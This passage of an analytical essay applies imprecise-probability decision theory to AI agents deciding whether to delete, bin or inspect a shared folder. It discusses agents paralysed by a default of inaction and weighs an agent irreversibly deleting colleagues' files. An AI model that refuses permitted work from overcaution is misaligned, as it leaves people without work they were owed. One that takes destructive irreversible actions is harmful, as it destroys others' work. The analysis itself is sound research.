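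Bradley and Steele explain the conflict with a committee whose members want the same things but hold different beliefs. Mrs. Black is sure that urn X has all the black marbles, and Mr. White is sure that it has all the white ones. Each would want to know which urn it is if they could then decide alone whether to bet. But the committee may not agree to look, because Mr. White will oppose the bet if the answer is X, and Mrs. Black will oppose it if the answer is Y. Each knows this in advance, and neither controls the committee's choice. They are like Odysseus, who would rather not be tied to the mast but expects to jump overboard if he is free when he hears the Sirens.

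The size of the loss therefore depends on the default. If the agent bet by default, it would still bet after either answer, so looking would cause no loss.

The case also shows that the phrase "value of information" can easily mislead when there are many models. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, distinguishes the range of values that the models give separately from the value to a decision maker who follows a particular rule. For the urn, the separate values run from 0 to 0.5. Iskandar measures the second kind by letting the decision maker choose a whole policy in advance. Under the worst-case rule, this value is 0, because a policy of betting after either answer guarantees 1. For an agent that looks first and applies the rule afterwards, the value is −1, and only this number predicts whether such an agent will want to look.

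Information can also be worth more under the rule than under any single model. In Iskandar's example, one action yields 1 under the first hypothesis and −1 under the second, and the other action yields the reverse. Learning the truth is worth at most 1 under any single model. It is worth 2 under the worst-case rule, because it raises the worst outcome from −1 to 1. If the agent can choose at random, the value falls to 1, because a fair coin toss between the two actions guarantees an expected 0.

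If the agent could see the marble's color before betting, it would bet on black and decline on white, and this would be worth 0.5 under every model. Iskandar proves that perfect information never has a negative value under the worst-case rule, because the best response to each possible truth is the same under every model. The urn's name, by contrast, causes trouble because the models disagree about whether "X" is good or bad news.

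Inspecting a folder is usually more like seeing the marble, but the agent may come across clues that are like the urn. Suppose good records show that 95% of folders on the drive are disposable. Half of all the folders carry a tag that nobody has explained, which might mark folders to keep or folders to clear. For now the agent can only delete the folder or leave it alone. Let s be the share of the folders with shared results that carry the tag. The expected payoff of deletion is then

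- 4.5 if the agent doesn't check for the tag,
- 10 − 11s if it finds the tag,
- 11s − 1 if it finds no tag.

If s can be anything from 0 to 1, the last two payoffs each range from −1 to 10. The agent deletes the folder if it hasn't checked for the tag, but leaves it alone after checking, whatever it finds. Checking lowers its payoff by 4.5 under every model.

### Permitting refusal without requiring it

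Bradley and Steele describe three claims that can't all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, having a set of models isn't irrational, and every plausible rule for choosing with a set of models sometimes allows such payments. They resolve the conflict by weakening the first claim, so that a good rule may allow an agent to avoid free evidence but must never require the agent to do so.

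They defend a permissive rule that lets an agent take any action unless another is better under every model. The rule sets no default, so after the agent learns the urn, it may either bet or decline, and it doesn't know beforehand which it will do. For Mrs. Black, looking could be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on how the agent responds to each answer. Not looking is worth 1, which is within that range, so neither option is clearly better and the rule permits both.

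The rule can never require the agent not to look, because not looking is never better than everything that might follow from looking. Whatever the agent learns, the action that any given model then ranks highest is permitted, since no other action beats it under every model. The agent might therefore choose exactly as it would using that model alone, and by Good's theorem this is at least as good, under that model, as not looking. The same argument applies to Isaac Levi's rule, which permits an action if it is best under at least one model.

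The worst-case rule does worse because it ranks all the options but violates independence, so mixing two options with the same third one can reverse their order. A worst-case agent would rather decline than bet when given urn X, and also when given urn Y, but would rather bet on both together than decline both. Bradley and Steele argue that any rule that allows this kind of reversal sometimes requires its followers to pay to avoid evidence. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld had reached similar findings in 2008 by testing the main rules on particular decision problems.

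In the urn case, however, the permissive rule lets the agent pay up to 1.5 to avoid learning the answer, although the bet it is protecting is worth only 1.

A more serious difficulty for an AI agent is that the argument assumes the agent doesn't know what it will do later. An agent following the unanimity rule does know, because the rule sets a default for when the models disagree. Looking is then worth 0 under every model, and the agent must again refuse to look. Replacing the default with a coin toss only reduces the loss. The agent would bet half the time after each answer, which is worth 0.5 under every model, and it would still give up anything below 0.5 to avoid looking. When designers specify how the agent handles disagreement, they remove the uncertainty that Bradley and Steele's result depends on.

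### Deciding before looking

The second row of the plan table is worth 1 under every model. An agent that could commit to this plan, and bet regardless of what it learned, would lose nothing by looking. Ye generalizes this idea into the principle that more evidence is always at least as good as less, provided the evidence is free and the agent is certain to follow the plan it judged best beforehand. Philosophers call such an agent resolute. A sophisticated agent, like the members of Bradley and Steele's committee, instead predicts its later choices and plans around them.

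Ye argues that evidence gives an agent more plans to choose from. Someone with a weather forecast that is right 90% of the time can carry an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and only 10% of dry ones. Nobody can do this with a forecast that is right 80% of the time. But a person with the better forecast can match any result of the worse one by following the better forecast seven times in eight and doing the opposite the rest of the time. The better forecast therefore offers every plan that the worse one does, and some others. Having more plans can't hurt an agent that will follow the best one by its original standard.

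This doesn't require a single probability distribution, or even certainty about updating correctly. It also helps with the clock. If the agent reads its evidence correctly 80% of the time, betting in line with its look at the clock loses 0.40 on average. A resolute agent would notice this in advance and plan to bet the opposite way, which gains 0.20.

In the urn case, commitment prevents the loss of 1 but adds nothing. Of the two plans that use the answer, one is better than always betting only if p is above 3/4, and the other only if p is below 1/4, so neither is better under every model. Every plan except always betting is worth less than 1 under some model, so any rule that makes looking acceptable under all the models must lead the agent to bet after both answers.

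This also applies to a proposal by Das that, as Ye reports, preserves the value of free evidence for agents that follow a particular decision rule. On this proposal, the urn inquiry is unreflective because the agent gives black a probability of exactly one half while knowing that, whatever it learns, its probability for black will soon be a range from 0 to 1. If its later opinions are out of line with its present ones in this way, it should not judge the later choice by the later opinions alone. A norm that covers both times can preserve the value of evidence, but for the urn it has to recommend the same plan as commitment does.

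*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives a reason to favor the earlier viewpoint. The worst-case agent fears that p is 0 after learning X and that p is 1 after learning Y. No single model implies both, so the agent is in effect using beliefs that were never in its set.

Lim's example is a policy tested on one population and proposed for another. The effect in the tested population is either −2 or +2, with equal probability, and the effect in the other population may differ from it by up to 1. The decision maker believes the average effect there is also zero, so before seeing any data, the worst expected loss from approving the policy is 0. If the decision maker applies the worst-case rule after seeing data of accuracy a, the worst expected loss averages 2a − 1, so better data makes the same policy look worse. With perfect data, the worst case is an effect of −3 after bad news and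 +1 after good news. But in any model where the bad effect is −3, the good effect must be +3 to keep the average at zero.

Lim proves that choosing after the data avoids this inconsistency exactly when the set has a certain structure. For the urns, this structure would mean that the contents of each could vary freely, whatever was in the other. The bet would then range from −1 to 3 even before the agent looked, so a worst-case agent would decline it from the start and lose nothing by learning which urn it was. Lim also shows that, under this condition, more informative data is never worth less. But an agent that adopted such a set just to be consistent would discard its knowledge that there are ten marbles of each color, which made the bet attractive.

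The free variation does make sense if an opponent can respond to the answer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) finds that the right choice under the worst-case rule depends on whether an imagined adversary picks the distribution before or after seeing what the agent observes. Committing to bet is safe if somebody filled the urns before the coin toss, but if they can swap the marbles afterwards, every urn the agent bets on could be all white, so committing would be a mistake.

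### Keeping the earlier choice as the default

An agent can avoid the loss by changing its default after a probe. This gives the same protection as comparing every possible plan, and a result about trust shows how to do it.

Some philosophers have argued that dilation is incompatible with trusting one's better-informed self. If the agent knows that its range for black will soon be 0 to 1, and trusts that future opinion, it seems it should adopt that range now. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, proposes a weaker kind of trust. An agent trusts an expert if, after learning only that a bet is favorable under all the expert's models, the agent finds it favorable under all its own. Molinari proves that an agent with a set of models always trusts its informed self in this sense if every model gives each possibility a positive probability.

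Suppose an agent choosing between two options picks one, and after seeing the evidence may switch only if all its updated models favor the switch. The proof implies that the agent will never object to this arrangement, and will strictly prefer it if a switch is possible. Molinari presents this as one sense in which such agents value evidence, but accepts that they may still pay to avoid evidence when they choose in sequence.

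The arrangement also suggests a repair for the unanimity rule. Let a₀ be what the agent would do without the probe, and make a₀ the default afterwards. The agent then leaves a₀ only for an action that every updated model ranks higher. If b(e) is what it does after result e, then under every model

$$\sum_e \Pr(e)\,E[u(b(e))\mid e]\;\ge\;\sum_e \Pr(e)\,E[u(a_0)\mid e]\;=\;E[u(a_0)].$$

Each switch raises the expected payoff under every model, and if there is no switch, nothing changes. Looking is therefore at least as good as not looking under every model, for any number of options. In the urn case, a₀ is to bet. Neither answer makes switching better under every model, so the agent bets and expects a payoff of 1. It could get the same result by betting first and looking afterwards, as long as it could still cancel and treated the placed bet as the status quo.

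This kind of commitment is less demanding for a unanimity agent than for a worst-case agent. After learning X, the worst-case agent values declining at 0 and betting at −1, so keeping to its plan means acting against its own ranking, which opponents of resolute choice consider irrational. The unanimity agent does not rank the two options at that point. It only has to settle the disagreement in favor of its earlier choice, and it can still switch if all its models come to agree on switching.

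I. J. Good thought his theorem justified Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should use all the evidence they have. Bradley and Steele reply that the principle is about forming beliefs, whereas the theorem is about whether to seek more evidence. An agent that bets whichever answer it gets can still use that answer to update every model correctly.

However, the repair removes the safe default just when the agent has new doubts. In the tag example, a₀ is to delete the folder. If the agent finds the tag, the chance of destroying shared results rises from 5% to 10% under one of its models, enough to make deletion a mistake under that model. The agent deletes the folder anyway, because the tag makes deletion safer under other models. Designers who chose inaction as the default so that the agent would stop when in doubt would probably not accept this. They can keep that protection only if they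 accept that the agent will sometimes do better, by its own standards, to avoid gathering information.

The agent must also work out a₀ honestly before it looks, and its commitment covers only results that it foresaw. Suppose it checks for the tag and instead finds a note saying that the drive belongs to a hospital, which none of its hypotheses allowed for. The proof assumes that the agent conditions the models it already has, so it doesn't justify keeping the commitment once the agent has to add new ones. The commitment should then lapse, but the agent needs a way to tell such a surprise from an ordinary result.

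Writing out a complete plan in advance would not solve this, and it quickly becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no checks have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so with two actions available there are 2¹⁰²⁴ plans. Using a₀ as the default avoids listing them, because the agent only has to consider the answers it gets.

A more informative probe may make the commitment unnecessary. If opening the folder to inspect it subtracts 0.1 from the value, as in the original example, inspecting is worth 9.4 when 95% of folders are disposable. Whether or not the agent has seen the tag, inspecting is at least 8.8 better than doing nothing under every model. The agent therefore opens the folder in either case, even with inaction as its default, and checking for the tag does no harm.

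## Would every plausible model agree to an intermediate action?

The unanimity rule lets the agent open the folder because every model in its set predicts a gain from doing so. It would be convenient if this were typical. Checking first, or taking a step that somebody can undo, looks like a compromise that optimists and pessimists should both accept. The reasoning behind this has three premises:

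1. Under every plausible model, an intermediate action costs little.
2. Under every plausible model, the agent can expect to gain something from learning more or from keeping its options open.
3. Under every plausible model, the gain is larger than the cost.

If all three premises are true, the agent has no reason to object under any model, and it takes the intermediate action. The third premise is needed even when the action's downside is small, because under the unanimity rule a single model in which the gain is smaller still is enough to block the action.

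The folder example has only two hypotheses, so the third premise reduces to a threshold. Let G be what an action gains over doing nothing if the folder is disposable, and B what it loses if the folder holds shared results. The action is better than doing nothing under a given model when qG is larger than (1 − q)B, which means that

$$q>\frac{B}{G+B}.$$

| Action | Gain if disposable | Loss if shared results | Passes only if every q is above |
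|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | 100 | 10/11, about 0.91 |
| Move to bin | 9 | 2 | 2/11, about 0.18 |
| Inspect, then decide | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Wait, then decide | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest q in the agent's set is 0.10, so inspecting and waiting pass, while the bin and deletion fail. The bin shows the problem with the first premise, because a loss of 2 is small next to the 100 from a wrong deletion but still too much under a model that gives the bin only a 10% chance of being useful. The loss is also 2 only if colleagues can get the folder back. If the restore has only a 90% chance of working, the threshold rises to 0.57.

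The second premise can fail when a probe is unreliable. Suppose that instead of opening the folder, the agent scans the file names, and that this gives the right answer 90% of the time for either kind of folder. Deleting after a "disposable" result is worthwhile only if q was above 10/19, or about 0.53, before the scan. Under any model with a lower q, the agent would leave the folder alone whatever the result, so the scan would be useless even if it took no time or effort. At q = 0.10, even such a scan would have to be right more than 98.9% of the time to be useful.

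### Models with nothing to learn

A model that is already certain causes the same failure even when the probe is perfect. The model with q = 0 blocks the inspection and would still block it if the fee were a thousand times smaller.

The model at the other extreme, with q = 1, does not block the inspection. Under this model, the inspection will show that the folder is disposable, and the agent will then delete it for a total of 9.9. Deleting at once would be worth 10, but the rule compares the inspection with the default, which is worth 0. So the veto comes only from a model under which the default is certain to be right.

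If each member of the agent's "committee" is a single hypothesis, no member has any uncertainty for a probe to resolve, so the committee never has a reason to probe. Suppose a perfect probe reduces the agent's payoff by c, and the action is worth u under one member's hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, probing beats doing nothing only if u is larger than c, and then acting immediately is better still. So if every member would approve probing, every member would also approve acting without it, and would prefer that. To make probing worthwhile, the designers would need to have each member assign some probability to its own hypothesis being wrong, or use the agent's overall probabilities to decide when to probe.

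Settled models arguably don't belong in the plausible set. An agent with poor evidence about a folder has no basis for certainty, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at 0. But excluding settled models is not enough, because a model with q = 0.001 also blocks an inspection with a fee of 0.1, since its expected gain under that model is only 0.01. The rule allows an inspection with a fee of c only if every q is above c/10. A designer can lower the fee or find evidence that rules out the lowest values of q, such as records of similar folders. An agent in an unfamiliar workplace has no such records, so the rule is most likely to block inspections where the agent knows least.

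### The value of information across a set of models

The same test works for problems with more hypotheses and more actions. Iskandar calculates the value of perfect information under each model in the set and calls the range from the lowest value to the highest an envelope. Buying the information is worthwhile under every model if its price is below this range, and under none if its price is above it. If the price falls within the range, the answer depends on the model.

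Let D(a, h) be what the agent loses if it chooses action a when h is true, compared with the best action for h. Perfect information removes this loss, so under a model p it is worth

$$V(p)=\min_a\sum_h p(h)\,D(a,h).$$

The minimum appears because, without the information, the agent would choose the action with the smallest expected loss. In the folder example, doing nothing loses 10 if the folder is disposable, and deleting it loses 100 if it holds shared results. Before any fee, V is therefore the smaller of 10q and 100(1 − q).

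For each action, the sum is a straight line as the probabilities vary. The minimum of several straight lines is concave, meaning it can't dip in the middle, so its lowest value must be at an edge of the set. For the folder, V is 1 at q = 0.10 and 5 at q = 0.95, so the envelope's lower end is 1, well above the fee of 0.1. Its upper end is 9.09, at q = 10/11, where deleting and doing nothing are equally good and the agent has the most to gain from finding out.

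When the plausible set consists of a finite list of distributions and all their mixtures, Iskandar finds the lower end by calculating V for each distribution on the list and taking the smallest. The upper end may be at a mixture, so it needs a linear program, a standard kind of optimization. If the listed distributions are G₁ to G_K, the program chooses weights w₁ to w_K that add up to 1, and makes t as large as possible while keeping

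$$t\le\sum_k w_k\,E_{G_k}[D(a,h)]\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The unanimity rule needs only the lower end, which is easier to compute than the upper end. Requiring the lowest value to exceed the fee is stricter than the rule, because V compares the information with the best immediate action under each model, not with the default. At q = 1, for example, V is 0 even though inspecting is far better than doing nothing.

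Iskandar also proves a limit on how quickly V can change between two models. For the folder, shifting one percentage point of probability from one hypothesis to the other changes V by at most 1. Under a model that gives either hypothesis 99.9%, the inspection is therefore worth at most 0.1 before the fee, which is almost the same as under a settled model.

In Iskandar's worked example, a health system chooses between standard care for the side effects of chemotherapy and a more expensive treatment that keeps more patients out of hospital. The evidence supports twelve distributions, which combine three readings of the treatment data, two estimates of the baseline risk and two estimates of hospital mortality. Under the reference distribution, the new treatment is better by about £150 per patient and perfect information is worth about £329. Across the twelve distributions and their mixtures,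 the value of perfect information ranges from £84 to £514. The maximum occurs at a mixture under which the two treatments tie. No single distribution gives more than £349.

Perfect information is therefore worth buying under every distribution if it costs £50 per patient, and under none if it costs £800. At £250, an analyst using only the reference distribution would buy it, although it is worth less than that under some of the others. Under the worst-case rule it is worth about £189, so a decision maker following that rule would pay £150, even though the information is worth only £84 under one distribution. Real studies leave some uncertainty, so they are worth less than these figures suggest.

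Partial information is harder to check, because V is no longer always concave. For example, half the folders carry an unexplained tag. Looking for the tag is worth 0.5 if either all or none of the folders with shared results carry it. It is worth 0 if their share is anywhere between 1/11 and 10/11, because deletion is then the better choice whether or not the agent finds the tag. An agent that consulted only its two most extreme models would look for the tag, even though looking has no value under most of the other models. Even the 0.5 assumes that the agent responds to the tag as each model recommends, which it can't do if it must satisfy all of them.

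### Smaller steps

If the models won't agree to delete the folder, perhaps they would agree to delete a tenth of it. Under Bewley's rule this never helps. Let the agent take action f to the extent λ, between 0 and 1, and keep to the default g for the rest. If gains and losses are proportional to the size of the step, then under every model

$$E_p[u(f_\lambda)]-E_p[u(g)]=\lambda\,\big(E_p[u(f)]-E_p[u(g)]\big).$$

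Multiplying a negative number by a positive λ leaves it negative. Deleting a tenth of the folder is worth 11q − 10, which is positive only if q is above 10/11, the same threshold as before. If each step also subtracted a fixed 0.1 from the value, the threshold for deleting a tenth would rise slightly, to 0.918.

Only a better ratio of gain to loss lowers the threshold. At q = 0.10, an action's possible gain must be more than nine times its possible loss. Using the bin gains 9, so it would be worthwhile under every model if the loss to colleagues from having to retrieve a folder were less than 1 instead of 2. Leaving a note about where the folder went might reduce the loss enough.

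A small step can improve the ratio if the agent learns as much from it as from a large one. The earlier plan of deleting 1% of the folder first, to see whether anyone complains, gains 8.02 if the folder is disposable and loses 1 if it isn't. Its threshold is therefore 0.11, and it only just fails under the models closest to q = 0.10. If deleting half a percent were enough to prompt a complaint, the threshold would fall to 0.06 and the plan would pass.

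### Fewer models for smaller stakes

Small steps are more likely to pass under Hill's theory, because fewer models count when little is at stake. Suppose that models with q below 0.30 count only in choices that could lose more than 10. Using the bin can lose at most 2, so the agent judges it by the models with q from 0.30 to 0.95, and it passes, but deletion still fails. Similarly, a settled model in which the agent has little confidence might not count in a decision about an inspection that can lose only 0.1.

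The drawback is that small steps can add up to a large one. In Hill's urn example, someone might prefer n + 1 copies of the small bet to n copies, for every n from 0 to 99,999, and still have no preference between 100,000 copies and no bet at all. Hill accepts this and weakens the axiom of transitivity, which would otherwise require the person to prefer the 100,000 copies. If only models with q above 0.92 counted in choices with stakes of up to 1, the deleting agent could likewise delete the folder 1% at a time, although it would never agree to delete the whole folder at once.

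Whether this can happen depends on how the stakes are measured. Hill lists five possible measures without choosing among them. The table applies three of them to two of the agent's choices. By the second choice, the agent has already deleted 99% of the folder without learning whether anyone needed it.

| Measure of the stakes | Inspect, or do nothing | Delete the last 1%, or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Worst loss that either option could lead to | 0.1 | 100 |
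| Largest difference between the options under any hypothesis | 9.9 | 1 |
| Difference between the options under the hypothesis with the worst payoff | 0.1 | 1 |

The worst-loss measure gives the most sensible results here. It rates the inspection as low-stakes and the last deletion as high-stakes, provided that the agent counts the files it has already deleted. The second measure rates the inspection as the riskier of the two because its possible gain is so large. But the worst-loss measure also has a defect. If the drive is nearly full and a colleague's job may crash, a loss of 20, every choice has stakes of at least 20, and the agent has to consider all the pessimistic models again even for an inspection.

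When the relevant models still disagree, the agent needs another way to choose. Hill describes two. A decision-maker can use only the beliefs that are secure enough for the stakes, like a government that bases its climate policy on scientific certainties. Or they can use all their beliefs, including hunches, like an entrepreneur who follows a gut feeling. A hunch seems a poor reason to delete a colleague's files, so designers tend to use a default instead.

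### An intermediate action as the default

Making an intermediate action the default avoids the need for agreement. Suppose the agent can bin the folder, delete it or leave it alone, and binning is the default. Deleting is better than binning only if q is above 98/99, and leaving the folder alone is better only if q is below 2/11. Neither condition holds for every model, so the agent bins the folder. When doing nothing was the default, the agent did not bin the folder, because binning was not better under all of these models.

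However, the models with q below 2/11 still predict a loss, and the designers need a reason to override them. They might argue that the loss is never more than 2 per folder, or that the people who use the drive have agreed to let agents bin unlabeled folders. The second reason seems stronger, because a default applies repeatedly, so small losses add up. If the agent bins 1,000 folders and q = 0.10 is right for all of them, the expected loss is 900. Inspecting them can't lose more than 100 in total. Where inspection is possible, the agent will choose it even if binning is the default, because inspection does better under every model.

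Designers can also use a weaker standard of agreement. The conclusion of the opening argument was that no model gives a reason to object, but Bewley's rule requires a strict improvement under every model. Under a settled model with q = 0, waiting and doing nothing are both worth 0, so Bewley's rule blocks waiting. A weaker rule would allow any action that is at least as good as doing nothing under every model and better under at least one. Waiting would then pass, but the inspection would still fail because of its fee.

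A looser rule would also accept small losses under some models, perhaps up to 0.1 per folder. It would need a limit on the total loss, since 10,000 losses of 0.1 are as bad as ten wrong deletions.

Sometimes two intermediate actions both beat doing nothing under every model, but which of the two is better depends on the model. If the agent's set of models started at q = 0.02 instead of 0.10, inspecting would be worth 0.1 and waiting 0.16 under the most pessimistic model. At q = 0.95, inspecting is worth 9.4 and waiting 7.6.

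The agent can safely choose either inspecting or waiting. A simple method is to adopt the first action that every model ranks above doing nothing, then switch only to an action that every model ranks higher still. The result depends on the order in which the agent considers its options, but it is better than doing nothing under every model. If the rule instead required the chosen action to beat every alternative under every model, no action would qualify, and the agent would go back to doing nothing, which every model ranks below both inspecting and waiting.

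### When the agent is unaware of many possibilities

So far we have assumed that the agent's models cover everything that matters. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that this is never true for impartial altruism, the aim of doing the most good for everyone affected, wherever and whenever they live. People with this aim have not thought of many of the possible consequences of their actions, and they can picture others only in outline. They could fill in the details in many defensible ways, and DiGiovanni counts one action as better than another only if it is better under all of them. This is in effect the unanimity rule with an extremely wide plausible set. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

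DiGiovanni applies this to cautious actions too, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer or leaving the decision to better-informed successors. DiGiovanni argues that we can't control the effects of such choices precisely enough, or compare the resulting futures well enough, to say that the choices help on balance. This challenges the first premise, because under some ways of filling in the details, waiting and learning have large and harmful side effects. As a modest example, colleagues might notice that the agent always uses a recoverable bin and stop making their own backups.

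The argument mostly doesn't apply to the folder agent. DiGiovanni thinks people can trust their judgment where they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases, and most work on a shared drive meets both conditions. In *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an online discussion, DiGiovanni also accepted that the argument would probably not apply to someone trapped in a box, whose actions have very limited effects, but could not think of a real case like it. The objection is more serious for an agent whose actions could affect many people for a long time.

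The thread was part of an event on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. The site also ran an essay competition on the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition received 76 entries and that the winning essays did not significantly change the minds of the three judges, who included DiGiovanni.

*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* is the entry closest to the option-value argument. It compares committing to action A now with gathering information first and then choosing between A and B. A better-informed successor can still choose A, so whatever they discover, they will rate their own choice at least as highly as A. This follows from the structure of the options, so nobody has to predict what the successor will learn. Gathering the information must not remove any options or have large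 consequences of its own. DiGiovanni doubts that real decisions meet the second condition, so the essay shows what would justify waiting but not that anyone faces a decision where those conditions hold. The agreement is also only weak, and even a small fee would end it.

*The Learning Trap*, which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote for the competition, uses simulations instead. In the first, an agent has 500 rounds to choose among ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth 0. One version of the agent starts a project only if its expected value is positive even under the most pessimistic model. It never started one in 300 runs, so it learned and earned nothing. Another version had the same models but picked at random among the options that no other option clearly beat. It earned about 670, roughly the same as an agent with a single set of probabilities,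 and the number of options it couldn't rule out fell from eleven to one.

The result is a strong warning about inaction as a default when an agent can learn only by acting. But the agent that never acted was also shortsighted, because it judged each project by its immediate payoff. Under its most pessimistic model, the average project yields −1.5 per round. If a single trial revealed a project's true value, the trial would lose 1.5 on average, but the chance of finding a good project would be worth about 15 over the remaining rounds. The trial would then be worthwhile even under the pessimistic model. The simulated feedback was noisy, which weakens the case for a trial.

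Another of the essay's simulations compares whole plans. An agent can stay in a familiar field that pays 1 per round, or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability p the new field pays 2 per round, and otherwise the agent loses 50 once and retreats. Entering is the better plan if p is above 0.84 with 10 rounds to go, above 0.34 with 100 and above 0.09 with 500. With 500 rounds to go, entering is therefore better under all of the agent's models even if their values of p range from 0.15 to 0.9. A settled model with p = 0 would still block the plan, however many rounds remained.

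DiGiovanni responds that we don't know how many rounds we have. If the plausible set includes a horizon of 100 rounds, the models with p below 0.34 block the plan again. DiGiovanni adds that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that could reverse the verdict, and denies ever having said that people should default to inaction. In *AMA* (2026), a question-and-answer session, DiGiovanni attributed our cluelessness mostly to theory that nobody has developed yet. So learning might eventually help, although DiGiovanni expects it to be very hard.

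West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unawareness as unfinished thinking. Often a person already has the relevant facts and hasn't yet worked out what follows from them. Let v be the current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let R be the total squared change that the person expects from further thought. If they can't predict the direction of their own future revisions, the chance that more thought would reverse the ranking is at most

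$$\frac{1}{1+v^2/R}.$$

With v = 3 and R = 1, this is 10%. The person can keep thinking until the limit is low enough and then act. The chess program Stockfish similarly searches for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing.

West assumes that people tend to think of the most important considerations first, which keeps R small after a while. A commenter objected that chess programs can judge unfamiliar positions because they have trained on many similar ones, while the distant future may resemble nothing we have seen. West agreed that this is a reason to doubt estimates of R, though the formula still holds. An agent with many models would have to use the largest R. If that were 36 instead of 1, the limit would be 80%, and more thinking would remain the natural choice.

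Two of the prizewinners question the unanimity rule. Elliott Thornley argues that if an option isn't best under any model, some random mixture of the others beats it under every model. Suppose the agent compromises by deleting half the folder, and dividing it up adds 0.1 to the loss. Under every model, it would do better to toss a coin between deleting everything and deleting nothing. Thornley recommends options that are uniquely best under at least one model. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, replies that being uniquely best under one model is very weak support, since the option may look terrible under others. For example, if the agent can't inspect, wait or use the bin, deletion is uniquely best at q = 0.95 but has an expected loss of 89 at q = 0.10.

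Magnus Vinding would score actions by degree instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. One formula in Vinding's essay compares two actions by taking the midpoint of each one's range of expected payoffs and dividing the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. Compared with doing nothing, the inspection scores 1.21, the bin 0.81 and deletion −0.90. A score above 1 means the action is better than doing nothing under every model. Adding the settled model with q = 0 lowers the inspection's score only to 0.98, whereas the unanimity rule would then reject the inspection outright. Vinding expects such measures to favor research and flexible resources.

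Clifton's main worry is that nobody can say exactly where the plausible set ends, so the scores are uncertain too. For instance, raising the lowest q from 0.10 to 0.20 increases the bin's score from 0.81 to 1.05.

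## When gathering information is itself dangerous

In the original folder example, inspecting could lose at most 0.1 in wasted effort. If there is also a 1% chance that opening the folder sets off a script that destroys other work on the drive, a loss of 100, the expected payoff of inspecting drops by 1, to 10q − 1.1. Under the most skeptical model in the agent's set, with q = 0.10, the expected payoff falls from 0.9 to −0.1, so the unanimity rule blocks inspection. At q = 0.95, the expected payoff is still 8.4.

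Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because this information isn't free in Good's sense. The agent would also need to know the chance of an accident. At q = 0.10, inspecting is worthwhile only if that chance is below 0.9%, and an agent that is new to a shared drive can hardly estimate a probability that small. The risk also accumulates, so an agent that opens 100 folders like this one has a 63% chance of at least one accident.

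### Trying everything

A reinforcement-learning agent learns what an action does mainly by taking it. Much of the theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which makes this safe because no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

Their agent takes an action at each step, then sees an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know its environment, which could be any whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. The value V of a policy is the average future reward that the agent can expect from it, with distant rewards counting for less. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment ν,

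$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)\;\to\;0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Here h_t is everything that has happened up to step t, and V\* is the value of the best policy from that point on. The standard is undemanding in one way, because it measures the agent's performance only from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent in a trap where every action earns nothing meets the standard whatever it does.

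An agent that achieves strong asymptotic optimality puts itself in danger. For any event E, such an agent will, with probability 1, either make E happen or lose access to it. The agent has access to E if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would bring about E with at least some fixed positive probability. If E is the agent's own destruction, then the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because even a pen gives a person the means to destroy themselves, and an advanced agent with no such means has lost most of its abilities.

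The theorem assumes that, in the true environment, the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. This assumption, called No Heaven, is needed because an agent that had secured near-perfect rewards forever would have no reason to explore.

1. Suppose that in some recurring situation the agent tries a certain plan only a limited number of times, say four.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the fifth try, and then pays the maximum reward forever. Nothing the agent ever sees rules this environment out.
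3. In the second environment, trying the plan once more has a value of 1. The agent never does so, and by No Heaven its value stays below 1. It therefore fails to be asymptotically optimal in that environment, which contradicts the starting assumption.
4. So the agent tries every plan infinitely often. If a plan has at least a probability ε of causing E each time, the chance that E still hasn't happened after n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

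If ε is 1%, that chance is below 1% after 500 tries. A similar theorem covers agents that approach the optimum only on average over time.

The theorem doesn't specify when any of this would happen, and an agent might work safely for centuries first. It doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out some environments from the start, such as one whose designers know that its test area contains nothing it could permanently break. Nor does it apply to an agent that is willing to miss out on something. For example, an agent that maximizes expected reward under a single set of probabilities may stop exploring when the odds look poor.

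Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the date comes at step 101. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether jumping from a great enough height would enable them to fly. They sensibly never tested it, even though that might have meant giving up flight.

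An agent that follows the unanimity rule and defaults to inaction also forgoes benefits, often far too many, as in the simulations described earlier. The theorem rules out the obvious remedy, which is to require that the agent eventually learn the best policy in every environment.

### Leaving the exploring to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward given its current beliefs. When it needs to explore, it hands control to a mentor, who could be a person or another AI system that people already trust. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but has to avoid the disasters the designers worry about.

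The difficult part is deciding when to hand over. Mentee starts with probabilities for what its environment is like and for what policy the mentor follows. It measures the information in an experience by how far the experience would shift those probabilities, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each step, it hands over with probability

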